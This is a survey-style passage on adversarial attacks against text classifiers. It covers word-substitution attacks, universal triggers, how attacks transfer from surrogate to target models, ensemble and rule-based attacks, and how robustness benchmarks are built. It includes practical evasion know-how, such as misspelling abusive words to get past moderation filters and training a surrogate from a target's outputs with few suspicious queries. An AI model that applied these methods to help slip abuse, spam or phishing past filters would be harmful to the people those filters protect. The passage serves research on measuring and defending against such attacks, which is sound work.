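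Moderation is a hard case because the word the model relies on is often the one that makes the text abusive. In a film review, "a slow and clumsy film with a dull script" has three words that carry the judgement, each with plenty of negative near-synonyms, but an insult may depend on a single word. Suppose a model flags "the referee is a clown" because of "clown". Changing it to "juggler" would lower the score, but it would also remove the insult. "Buffoon" keeps the insult, but a model trained on abusive comments has probably learned that word as well. The attack needs a word that readers recognise as an insult but the model does not flag, and few such words exist. A misspelling avoids the problem as long as readers can work out the original word.

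### What the automatic checks miss

An attack can produce thousands of altered texts, and *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls manual checking inefficient and expensive. Most attacks therefore use automatic checks, but each can pass a text whose meaning has changed.

The most common check compares sentence vectors and rejects an altered text if its vector has too low a cosine similarity to the original's. Two texts that differ in one word usually have similar vectors, even if that word decides the label. BAE, an attack that takes its substitute words from BERT, requires a similarity of at least 0.936. Even so, *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) reports that human annotators gave BAE the lowest marks for preserving meaning among the four attacks they assessed.

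A similarity check that averages over sentences, as one common use of the similarity measure BLEURT does, is more likely to miss a change in meaning when the text is long. If nine sentences of a news item are unchanged and score 1, and the tenth reverses the story and scores 0.3, the average is still 0.93.

Checks on single words miss different changes in meaning. TextFooler's word embedding pushes synonyms together and antonyms apart, but it gives each word one vector whatever the context, which may be how "ride" became "motorbike". A part-of-speech check allows "riveting" to be replaced with "baffling" because both are adjectives. A limit on character edits allows "now funny" to become "not funny" because only one letter changes.

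Replacing "a summer's day" with "a winter's day" changes the meaning but introduces no grammatical error for a checker to flag. Grammar checkers also miss errors that people notice. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), the open-source checker LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the altered texts, while human readers reported errors in 38.9%.

Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For n words it is exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(w_i | earlier words)), so a low value means the words were fairly predictable. An antonym is often as predictable as the original word. The instructions for human raters in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (2024) include a warning about this, with the example of replacing "destroy" with "save", which reads more naturally than the alternative "knock"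 but reverses the meaning.

Searching through many candidates makes these errors more likely to matter. If a check wrongly passes 1% of bad candidates, an attack that tries several hundred of them will probably find one that passes. Newer work still relies on these measures. *Q-FAKER* (2025) judges the quality of its altered texts by sentence similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors. *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (2025), a benchmark of defences, treats a change as acceptable if a proxy measure of distance stays within a set limit.

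### What human readers found

The researchers who developed the early attacks tested the altered texts on people, with encouraging results. Alzantot and colleagues reported that human evaluators classified their altered texts correctly and found them similar to the originals. Jin and colleagues claimed that TextFooler preserved meaning, grammar and the label that humans would choose. Later studies were much less favourable, partly because the researchers asked a different question. Two long reviews that differ in four words can be rated as similar even if one of those words reverses the verdict.

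Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and proposed a minimum average of 4. Texts altered by TextFooler averaged 3.28, and those altered by the genetic attack averaged 2.70. When judges saw a mix of original reviews and TextFooler's versions, they could tell which were which 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

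"Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language" used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler in a new version called TFAdjusted. It required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and it rejected any change that introduced a grammar error. Human ratings of how well the altered text preserved meaning rose to between 3.94 and 4.18. The attack's success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB reviews, from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp and from 86.6% to 10.6% on the short MR reviews. The limit on word similarity mattered most, and without it, success on MR rose to 52.9%.

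Some of TFAdjusted's remaining successful attacks reveal real weaknesses. For example, changing "film" to "films" in a review that begins "Skip the film" flipped BERT's classification. The strict limits may also hide other weaknesses, since Hauser and colleagues found that these limits exclude many substitutions that people accept.

This experiment also compared greedy and genetic searches under the same constraints. With TextFooler's constraints, the genetic search succeeded on 95.0% of MR reviews and the greedy search on 91.1%. With the strict constraints, the figures were 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's higher published success rate therefore came from its looser constraints. However, the genetic search needed over 40 times as many queries as the greedy search.

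Hauser and colleagues reached a harsher conclusion by having crowdworkers rate individual substitutions. They took 100 from each of four attacks on BERT and showed the crowdworkers each changed word with some surrounding text. The crowdworkers rated how much they agreed that the change preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 to 7. A substitution counted as valid if it averaged at least 5, or "somewhat agree". Only 24% of TextFooler's substitutions and 3% of BAE's were valid.

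Most attacks change several words, so Hauser and colleagues estimated the share of valid attacks as

P(valid attack) ≈ Σ_i p(i) × q^i

where p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words and q is the share of substitutions that are valid. With q = 0.24, an attack that changes one word has a 24% chance of being valid, but one that changes three has a chance of only 1.4%. The estimate came to around 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE, which is the basis for their claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

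The formula treats the substitutions in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimated share of valid attacks too high, because readers are harder to satisfy when they see several changes at once. But it could also make the estimate too low. Suppose about 24% of texts have good substitutes for every important word and the rest have none. Then q is still about 0.24, but about 24% of attacks are valid, however many words they change. The standard is also strict, since one poor substitution makes an attack invalid even if no reader would change the label.

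Dyrmishi and colleagues tested whether people would still give altered texts the correct label. They showed 378 people short reviews of films and businesses, both original and altered by nine attacks that had fooled DistilBERT. Participants gave the correct label to 71.9% of the altered texts and 88.8% of the originals. The researchers conclude that the attacks changed how people understood 28% of the texts, but participants also disagreed with the label on 11% of the originals, so about 17 percentage points is a fairer estimate of the attacks' effect.

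Four of the attacks appear in both studies:

| Attack | Meaning preserved (1–7, Hauser and colleagues) | Readers gave the correct label (Dyrmishi and colleagues) | Readers suspected a computer (Dyrmishi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 74.8% | 65.5% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 71.1% | 63.9% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 55.4% | 50.6% |
| Unaltered text | – | 88.8% | 21.4% |

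The two studies used different texts and questions but ranked the attacks in the same order on meaning and labels. BAE did worst on both, with labels barely better than chance, yet readers suspected its texts least. A word to which BERT assigns a high probability in context can look natural and still reverse the sentiment, so a fluency check would favour these texts.

### Correcting the success rate

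Multiplying a published success rate by the share of successes that keep the text's meaning corrects it for invalid attacks. If 90% of attacks fool the model but only 40% of those keep the meaning, the valid success rate is 0.90 × 0.40, or 36%. The other 54% of attacks fool the model but change the meaning.

The standard for a valid success can affect the success rate more than the attack does. Hauser and colleagues measured a 90.5% success rate for TextFooler on Yelp reviews. If a success is valid whenever readers still give the correct label, the 85.9% in the table lowers this rate to about 78%. If every substitution has to preserve the meaning, the 4% estimate lowers it to less than 4%. Both results are rough because the studies used different texts and target models, but anyone quoting a corrected rate needs to say which standard it uses.

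A corrected success rate is also a lower bound on how often valid attacks could succeed. An attack usually stops at the first text the model misclassifies, so if that text is invalid, the attack may miss a valid one it would have found by continuing. Rerunning the attack with stricter constraints, as Morris and colleagues did, avoids this problem as long as the constraints don't reject too many good substitutions.

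Studies since 2024 have found the same gap between automatic scores and human judgement. That year, the CheckThat! Lab, a research competition, asked teams to fool misinformation classifiers without changing what the texts meant. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that human raters found only 11% of its examples kept their meaning, and attributes the gap partly to BLEURT averaging over sentences. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports that 7% of the examples rated for a competing entry kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Nearly all of these came from attacks on a model with adversarial training, so the percentages are weak evidence about easier targets.

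Language models now do some of this judging. *LBA* used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assess film reviews that five label-only attacks had altered to fool BERT. GPT-4o classified 91.5% of the originals correctly. The attacks scored between 61% and 66% on the paper's measure of whether the altered reviews kept their meaning, and between 28% and 38% on fluency. A language model can check far more texts than a human panel can, but it is acting as a text classifier here, so the substitutions that mislead the target may also mislead it. Researchers should therefore compare its judgements with human ones on at least a sample of the altered texts.

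### Does the change have to go unnoticed?

All of these studies assume that a good attack should preserve the meaning, and several also expect the altered text to look natural. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, reject the requirement to look natural when the purpose is to study security. Someone trying to get an abusive message past a filter still needs it to be understood, but it doesn't matter if readers notice that the text was altered. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the model, preserving the message and using few queries above making small edits and keeping the grammar correct.

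To test whether altered text keeps its meaning, one study compared established attacks with a simple new one that misspells words and adds irrelevant ones. Annotators scored how well the texts that fooled the classifier kept the attacker's message, with a maximum score of 2.

| Attack | Fake reviews | Toxic posts |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues' simple attack | 1.78 | 1.98 |
| DeepWordBug (lighter setting) | 2.00 | 1.45 |
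| PWWS | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| TextFooler | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| BERT-Attack | 0.45 | 0.35 |

TextFooler's score halves between fake reviews and toxic posts, as one would expect if replacing the important word often removes the abuse. The attacks that misspell words preserve the message much better, though any reader can see the edits. So the usual constraints on naturalness can steer research towards attacks that a real evader would have little use for. (*TaeBench* (2024), which filters altered toxic texts for quality, describes such quality control as new for toxicity detectors, although Chen and colleagues had already had people score a sample.)

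The argument is weaker when the attacker has to deceive the reader as well as the model. Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better if they are fluent. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) adds fake reviews and phishing emails, whose recipients are often told to look for odd wording. A visible edit could also lead other users to report an abusive post, but the post doesn't have to fool its intended reader.

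How often readers suspect that a text has been altered depends on how researchers ask. Tonni and colleagues collected 3,715 ratings of film reviews, from 1 (certainly human) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). Originals averaged 2.05 and altered reviews 2.42, but the difference from the originals was not statistically significant for TextFooler or the genetic attack. If only ratings of 4 and 5 count as suspicion, readers suspected 27% of the altered reviews and 17% of the originals. If every rating above 1 counts, the figures are 71% and 61%. Dyrmishi and colleagues found 60% using a yes-or-no question, and a different question could have produced a different figure for the same attacks.

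Text length probably matters too. Dyrmishi and colleagues used texts of at most 50 words, whereas *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review scientific papers. Its readers found synonym swaps difficult to spot even when they knew that someone had tampered with the paper. Automatic measures are a poor substitute for asking people. Tonni and colleagues found almost no correlation (about −0.06) between people's suspicion and standard measures of word overlap with the original.

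The right standard therefore depends on what the altered text is for:

| Purpose | What has to survive | Does it have to look natural? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing whether abuse gets past a filter | The abusive message, as its audience reads it | No |
| Testing filters for phishing, fake reviews or false news | The deceptive message | Yes, to its intended victims |
| Testing a model on ordinary variation in wording | The correct label | Yes, or it isn't ordinary variation |
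| Adversarial training | The correct label | Preferably, because odd text can distort what the model learns |

A wrong label directly harms adversarial training because the model learns from it. When Morris and colleagues added TextFooler's 7,382 altered reviews to BERT's training data, accuracy on normal reviews fell. Adding the 825 reviews from TFAdjusted instead raised it slightly.

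## Why does an attack made on one model work on another?

The transfer rate is how often a text that fools a surrogate model also fools the target. If P altered texts fool the surrogate and Q of them also fool the target, the rate is Q/P. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) calls this the fooling rate.

The transfer rate is the share of texts fooling the surrogate that also fool the target, so it can be higher than the attack's success rate against the target. Suppose an attack alters 100 reviews, 90 of them fool the surrogate, and 36 of those 90 also fool the target. The transfer rate is 40%, but the success rate is 36%. The gap can be much larger when the surrogate is hard to fool. If only 20 of the 100 reviews fool the surrogate and 16 of those also fool the target, the transfer rate is 80% and the success rate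 is 16%. The transfer rate also includes mistakes that the target would have made anyway, unless the researchers first remove texts that it misclassifies unaltered.

Some targets are easier to fool than others, whatever the surrogate. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, correct for this with a base rate. They train the target model twice, with the same settings but different random starting weights, and measure how often texts altered to fool one copy also fool the other. In their example, model A has a base rate of 90% and model B has a base rate of 60%. Texts made on a third model, C, fool A 70% of the time and B 50% of the time. Relative to the base rates, the attack transfers better to B, where it falls 10 points short, than to A, where it falls 20 points short.

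### Which differences between models matter

Yuan and colleagues trained 63 classifiers. Sixty were convolutional (CNN) or recurrent networks (LSTM or bidirectional LSTM) of several depths. Each took as input whole words with one of four kinds of embedding, single characters, or words and characters together through a pretrained model called ELMo. The other three were BERT and two variants, RoBERTa and ALBERT.

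They attacked each model on 1,000 MR film reviews and 1,000 AG's News texts, using PWWS and the genetic attack with synonyms from WordNet. For each combination, they took 500 of the altered texts that had fooled the attacked model and tried them on the other models. They then compared surrogates that differed from the target in only one respect. The table gives the average shortfall from the base rate, in percentage points.

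| Difference between surrogate and target | AG's News, PWWS | MR, PWWS | AG's News, genetic | MR, genetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenisation | 28.6 | 28.5 | 3.0 | 4.9 |
| Architecture | 19.7 | 14.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Word embedding | 8.5 | 11.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Number of layers | 6.6 | 4.5 | 1.3 | 1.1 |

The order is the same in every column, but the gaps nearly disappear with the genetic attack. This could mean that the altered texts transfer well to every model, or that they transfer badly even to a second copy of the same model. These figures alone are not enough to tell which.

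An example in the study's appendix suggests why tokenisation matters so much. It lists how strongly each model reacts when each of eight synonyms replaces "storage" in a business news item. Each word-level model reacts identically to five of them, including "entrepot" and "storehouse", presumably because all five are missing from its vocabulary and become the same "unknown" token. The character-level models react differently to different synonyms. A rare synonym can therefore be unreadable to a word-level model while a character-level model still receives letters it can use.

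The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of tokenisation. Only the BERT family splits words into pieces, and those models also differ from the rest in architecture and pretraining. Similarly, the mixed word-and-character input is combined with ELMo's pretraining.

Transfer also depends on the direction. These are the raw transfer rates for PWWS on AG's News, without subtracting a base rate:

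| Surrogate | Target: LSTM | Target: bidirectional LSTM | Target: CNN | Target: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 39.4% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 38.7% | 42.0% | 33.7% | 18.3% |
| CNN | 34.3% | 33.4% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.6% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Texts that fool an LSTM also fool a BERT-type model 19.0% of the time, while texts that fool a BERT-type model also fool an LSTM 35.7% of the time. BERT-type models may be harder to fool in general, which could explain part of the gap. The asymmetry remains after a rough correction, which compares each figure with the transfer rate between models of the target's own family. BERT-type models are fooled 20.6 percentage points less often by texts that fool an LSTM than by texts that fool another BERT-type model (39.6%). For LSTMs, the equivalent drop from their within-family rate of 44.8% is only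 9.1 points.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the transfer of attacks to how the models use a text. Older networks often classify a text by a few keywords, so an attack can succeed by changing only those. BERT-type models rely on more words, and changes that fool them probably also affect the keywords the older networks depend on. An attacker would therefore do better to develop attacks on a BERT-type model. Character-level models are an exception, because they resist attacks developed on word-level models, and attacks developed on them transfer poorly to word-level models.

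### Attacking several models at once

An alteration that fools several models at once is less likely to exploit a peculiarity of any one of them. Yuan and colleagues therefore combine several surrogate models into an ensemble by averaging their logits, then attack the average as if it came from a single model.

Choosing the members is a search problem of its own, because there are about 68 million ways to pick six models out of 63. Yuan and colleagues use a genetic algorithm that scores a candidate set S by

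f(S) = (1/|T|) Σ_t max_s min_a r(s, t, a)

Here r(s, t, a) is the transfer rate from member s to target t with attack a, and T is the pool of target models. For each pair of models, the formula takes the rate for whichever attack transfers worse. For each target, it then takes the highest of these rates among members other than the target itself, and averages the results over the targets.

Suppose three target models take words, characters and word pieces as input, respectively. Attacks made on surrogate W, a word-level model, transfer to them at rates of 0.48, 0.22 and 0.18. The rates are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.17 for a second word-level model, and 0.35, 0.33 and 0.40 for a BERT-type model. If a set of surrogates is scored by averaging the best rate on each target, W alone scores 0.29. Adding the second word-level model leaves the score unchanged because its rate is lower than W's on every target.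 Adding the BERT-type model instead raises the score to 0.40.

The algorithm starts with random sets. It merges two of them, favouring those with high scores, then draws a new set of the right size from the merged one and sometimes replaces a member at random. It uses a precomputed table of pairwise transfer rates, so the search never requires attacking a whole ensemble.

The chosen ensembles usually transferred better than those picked by a senior researcher, who started with the model whose texts transferred best and added models that differed from it. The advantage was largest for small ensembles. Some ensembles beat the average base rate, meaning their texts fooled a model more often than texts made on a copy of it. The gains shrank beyond six members. A possible reason, based on the scoring formula, is that a new member helps only with targets that no existing member covers well, and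 the pool contains only a few distinct kinds of model. The six chosen for AG's News with PWWS already included recurrent and convolutional networks, several embeddings, ELMo and RoBERTa.

In *SEP-Attack*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to weighting every surrogate equally, because some resemble the unknown target more than others. The attacker cannot find the right weights without querying the target, so SEP-Attack tries several sets of weights that differ as much as possible. It draws many sets at random and selects a subset with probability proportional to a determinant, which is large when the weight vectors point in different directions. For two surrogates, the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) give a determinant of 1, while (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8) give 0.08.

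For each set of weights, the attack replaces more words than the rules allow, then undoes the least useful replacements until the text is within the limit. This reduces the damage from a poor initial ranking of the words. Finally, it favours texts whose close variants also fool the ensemble, because a text that works only in one exact form probably exploits a quirk of the surrogates.

Liu and colleagues report higher success rates on four datasets than earlier transfer attacks achieved, but they count an attack as successful if any one of K altered texts fools the target. Someone who can submit only one version should expect a lower rate.

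### Rules that need no search

An ensemble attack still has to search for good substitutions in each new text. Yuan and colleagues removed that step by distilling the ensemble's behaviour into word-replacement rules. Each rule specifies a class, a word and its substitute, and has a salience that measures how well the swap works on average. To compute salience, they tried every allowed synonym for every word in the training texts. For each swap, they added the fall in the ensemble's logit for the correct class to the rise in its logits for the other classes, then averaged over the places where the swap was possible.

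One rule replaces "clumsy" with "inelegant" in negative reviews. If the swap lowers the negative logit by 0.8 and raises the positive one by 0.5 in one review, and the changes are 0.4 and 0.1 in another, the rule's salience is the average of the two totals, (1.3 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.9. To alter a new text, the attacker applies the matching rules in order of salience, highest first, until a fixed share of the words has changed (30% in the tests below). The attacker needs no output from the target model to build or apply the rules.

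The table gives the share of texts on which each attack succeeded, with the average number of queries in brackets. Yuan and colleagues do not say whether they excluded texts that the target had misclassified before the attack.

| Texts and target | Rules | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG's News, average of 63 models | 69.0% (0) | 69.1% (176) | 82.4% (381) |
| AG's News, BERT | 33.0% (0) | 33.2% (178) | 65.5% (498) |
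| MR, average of 63 models | 87.7% (0) | 92.0% (98) | 95.8% (131) |
| MR, BERT | 58.3% (0) | 78.5% (98) | 92.8% (167) |

The rules do poorly against BERT on news, but so does PWWS, even with 178 queries per text, so poor transfer is not the main reason for the rules' low result. On film reviews, access to BERT's scores gives PWWS a 20-point advantage.

The 63 models include the six that supplied the rules, but this makes little difference. Even if the rules always fooled those six, the average for the other 57 on AG's News would be 65.7%. A more serious problem is that PWWS can stop as soon as the label changes, while the rules have no such stopping point, so they probably change more words for the same result. Some swaps are also doubtful. One rule for favourable film reviews replaces "average" with the harsher "mediocre".

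The method also worked on models that weren't used to build it. Yuan and colleagues repeated the process for SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which a model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. On three unseen models, the rules succeeded 68% to 74% of the time, compared with 68% to 76% for TextFooler, which used about 25 queries per text.

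Liu and colleagues criticise the rules for ignoring differences in meaning between texts. A rule averages over every context in which a word occurred, so it will make the same swap even where the swap has no effect or makes no sense.

### One phrase for every text

A universal trigger is simpler still, since the attacker puts the same few words in front of any text. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, look for the trigger t that minimises the average loss for the wrong class ỹ over a whole dataset:

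min_t E_x [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ]

The search starts from a placeholder such as "the the the". It puts this in front of each review in a batch, averages the gradient over the batch, and uses HotFlip's estimate to find replacements that would lower the loss. It then repeats this with new batches. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues banned words that express sentiment, because otherwise the search could return "amazing".

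The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and "comedy comedy blutarsky" cut its accuracy on negative reviews from 86.6% to 23.6%. Longer triggers work better. In the positive-to-negative attack, accuracy fell to 46% with a one-word trigger and 13% with a ten-word trigger.

To test transfer, Wallace and colleagues built one-word triggers for SNLI on two models and held out a third, which used ELMo. On pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, the five best triggers lowered accuracy by an average of 89 points on the two attacked models and 90 points on the held-out model. One of those triggers, "nobody", arguably changes the correct answer. The trigger "championship" is very unlikely to change it, but still left all three models with less than 1% accuracy.

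Triggers can also overfit the model they came from. In a question-answering task, one trigger made the original model give the attacker's chosen answer to 46.7% of "where" questions, but it worked on only 5.9% for a version with ELMo embeddings. Building the trigger on two training runs of the original model raised the ELMo version's rate to 30.7%, although the rates for two other targets barely changed.

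Strings like "zoning tapping fiennes" are easy to spot. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack that instead searches over the inputs to a text generator, which keeps the phrases closer to ordinary English. The phrase "Will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" reduced an LSTM's accuracy on negative reviews from 82.6% to 8.6%. Human raters judged 44% of the study's attack texts natural, compared with 23% for the earlier method and 83% for real text.

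Triggers that Song and colleagues built on an LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 on negative ones. Triggers built on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 points on positive reviews and 25 on negative ones. Averaged over both classes, the drop is about 33 points in both directions, so the asymmetry between LSTMs and BERT in the 63-model comparison doesn't appear here. With so few triggers, the result may depend heavily on which phrases the search found.

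### When the attacker lacks the target's training data

Yuan and colleagues trained every surrogate on the same texts as its target, which an outsider can rarely do. Attackers usually substitute public data for the same task, which *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* (2025) calls auxiliary data. Song and colleagues tested this with two collections of film reviews that differ in length and style. Triggers built on an LSTM trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank lowered the accuracy of an LSTM trained on IMDB by 29 points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones. Triggers built on the IMDB model lowered the Treebank model's accuracy by 34 and 30 points, respectively.

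*Q-FAKER* goes further, making only one attempt per text and never querying the target. Its surrogate is GPT-2 with one small trainable layer on top, trained on a different dataset for the same task. The attack keeps the first half of a text and has GPT-2 write the rest, using the surrogate's gradients to steer each word towards the wrong class. Among texts the target had classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 0.7% and 5.1% in two spam collections, but on 43.3% and 54.6% in two collections of sensitive information.

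The higher figures are hard to interpret. If the sensitive detail was in the second half, the new text may no longer contain it, in which case the target model's new label is correct. The comparison with other attacks is also unfair because the study limited them to ten queries, and TextFooler needs more than that just to rank the words in a twenty-word text.

An attacker who can query the target can also submit a collection of ordinary texts, record the outputs and train a surrogate to reproduce them. BBA, an attack that Liu and colleagues mention, trains its surrogate on the target's scores in this way. Such a surrogate can learn the target's errors as well as its correct verdicts. Scores reveal more than labels because they also indicate how close each text is to the threshold.

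The attacker queries the target at the start to train the surrogate, which can then be used for many attacks. If training takes 5,000 queries and the attacker goes on to alter 1,000 texts, that averages five queries per text. None of those queries has to contain an altered text, so a platform that watches for repeated near-identical drafts would find only their volume unusual. But the surrogate becomes less accurate whenever the operator retrains the target.

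### Shared data and fragile features

The models in these studies were trained on the same or similar texts, so they may have learned the same accidental patterns. In the MR collection, "toilet" is associated only with negative reviews and "bathroom" only with positive ones. Nothing about the words explains this difference, but any classifier trained on the collection can use it.

Yuan and colleagues measure such associations with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word w and a label z occur together to how often they would by chance. It is usually the logarithm of the ratio p(w, z) / (p(w) p(z)). If half of all reviews are negative, but 80% of reviews containing a certain word are negative, the ratio for that word and the negative label is 0.8 / 0.5, or 1.6.

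They then built a second set of replacement rules from these statistics alone. Those rules succeeded on 79.0% of film reviews and 39.6% of news items, averaged over the 63 models, compared with 87.7% and 69.0% for the rules from the ensemble. On this evidence, word counts account for most of the transfer on film reviews and more than half of it on news. But replacing up to 30% of the words with random synonyms would also cause some errors. Yuan and colleagues report no control for this, so the true share is probably lower.

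The triggers provide clearer evidence. "Nobody" has the strongest association of any word with the label "contradiction" in SNLI. When Wallace and colleagues skipped the search and used strongly associated words directly, "tv" alone cut one model's accuracy from 89.5% to 1.5% on pairs where the second sentence follows from the first. The same approach had little effect in the question-answering task, so word statistics are only part of the explanation.

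Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of the patterns behind adversarial examples do help predict the label. They call a feature f useful if it agrees with the label y (+1 or −1) on average, so that E[y f(x)] > 0. It is robust if this still holds after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to each input. Suppose a feature is +1 when a review contains "outlandish" and −1 when it contains "bizarre", and it matches the label in 70 of 100 reviews. The average of y f(x) is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the feature is useful. But an attacker who can swap the synonyms can make it wrong every time, which lowers the average to −1. Training only for accuracy does not discourage a model from using such a feature, and two models trained on similar data are likely to learn the same ones.

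"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" reports an experiment on images. The researchers altered each training picture slightly so that a standard model assigned it to a wrong class, and then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the whole training set looked mislabelled. A new model trained on it still classified 43.7% of ordinary test pictures correctly, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. Learning from the visible content would have led the model to wrong answers, so it must have learned from the alterations.

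Ilyas and colleagues then trained five architectures on a set of this kind. The architectures that learned the most from it were also fooled most often by the original model's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but a separate experiment by Preetum Nakkiran supports the same conclusion. He constructed alterations that did not transfer, and models could not learn from them. His examples also show that adversarial examples can have sources other than fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the sharp division between fragile and robust features, arguing that both rest on the same underlying patterns.

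For text, the two accounts differ on whether an attack should transfer when the surrogate and the target learn from different data. It should if it exploits a pattern that really predicts the label, but not if it exploits an accident of one dataset. The transfer between the Stanford reviews and IMDB is therefore evidence that the patterns extend beyond a single dataset, at least within film reviews.

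Newer work points to superposition as a possible cause. A network often represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features share directions and interfere with one another. With three features spread evenly over two dimensions, 120 degrees apart, raising one by 1 lowers each of the others by 0.5. An attacker can therefore suppress one feature by altering another that seems unrelated, and the same alteration works on any model that arranges its features similarly.

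In synthetic experiments, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) found that transfer rose from 5% to 98% as the models' arrangements of features converged. It also found that correlations in the training data constrain these arrangements, which would connect this account to the role of shared data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reported supporting results from small models and one image classifier, but had no method for controlling superposition in real models. None of these results come from text classifiers.

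Some of the transfer also occurs because an alteration really changes the meaning of a review. Every accurate model should then change its classification, and an experiment that keeps the old label will record this as perfect transfer. Selecting texts that fool many models therefore also selects texts whose original labels are no longer correct. Using WordNet synonyms reduces this risk but does not remove it, as readers' labels for PWWS texts showed in the study by Dyrmishi and colleagues.

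### Transfer to language models

Few people would choose most of the 63 models for a new classifier today. A common alternative, which *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) attacks, is the zero-shot classifier. This is a language model that receives an instruction and a text and answers in words, which software then maps to a class. It needs no labelled training texts for the task. Attacks developed on a surrogate trained on a labelled dataset should transfer poorly to such a model if transfer depends mainly on accidents of that dataset, but better if it depends on patterns common in the language generally.

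Belde and colleagues attacked Llama 3 directly, using the model's own probabilities, so their results do not show whether attacks transfer better to some kinds of model than to others. Liu and colleagues tested transfer attacks on language models and report that theirs beat the alternatives, but that result does not compare kinds of target.

*Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) has a more suitable design, although its classifiers sort network traffic instead of prose. The attacker trains one surrogate model on public data and never queries the targets. It then gives the same altered examples to language models and conventional classifiers, so any difference in success must come from the targets.

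A similar study of text would still need a base rate for each target. Researchers can easily measure one for a small classifier by training it twice. Few could afford to train a large language model a second time, so they would need a substitute, such as two versions of the same model or one model given two differently worded instructions.

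## How are robustness benchmarks built?

A robustness benchmark puts every model through the same test, so its results are easier to compare than those of separate attack papers. Most benchmarks are fixed sets of altered texts. They depend on transfer, because texts altered to fool one model must remain difficult for models trained later. Other benchmarks collect new texts in rounds or generate them for each model.

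### Machine-made sets

One way to build a fixed set is to run many attacks and keep the best results. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, did this for five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests. One task is to classify film reviews, and the others compare two texts, for example to decide whether two questions mean the same. The benchmark, AdvGLUE, draws on 14 methods. They include TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack, attacks that paraphrase a sentence or add irrelevant material, and existing collections of difficult examples that people wrote by hand. Most of the machine-made texts had to pass four steps:

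1. The attack alters a text to fool one of three surrogate models: BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models.
2. The text stays in only if it also fools the other two.
3. An automatic check rejects word-level attacks that change more than 15% of the words. For sentence-level attacks, it keeps the texts most similar to the originals.
4. Five crowdworkers label the text. At least four must agree, and their label must match the original one.

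The test set has 4,978 texts. Wang and colleagues skipped the last step for 1,760 of them because they considered handwritten examples and texts with added distractions already valid.

Few attacks survive this process. On film reviews, TextFooler's success rate against the surrogates was 95.4% before filtering and 9.0% after it. Wang and colleagues conclude that around 90% of the altered texts changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but their breakdown doesn't support that figure. The automatic steps removed 60% to 80% of the texts, mostly for reasons unrelated to meaning. About 30 of every 100 successful attacks reached the crowdworkers, who still rejected roughly 18 of them, or about 60%.

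The scores below are averages over the five tasks, except in the last column.

| Model | Ordinary GLUE | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE film reviews only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.8 | 33.7 | 33.0 |
| ELECTRA | 93.2 | 41.7 | 58.6 |
| RoBERTa | 91.4 | 50.2 | 58.5 |
| T5 | 90.4 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| ALBERT | 91.9 | 59.2 | 66.8 |
| DeBERTa | 92.7 | 60.9 | 57.9 |

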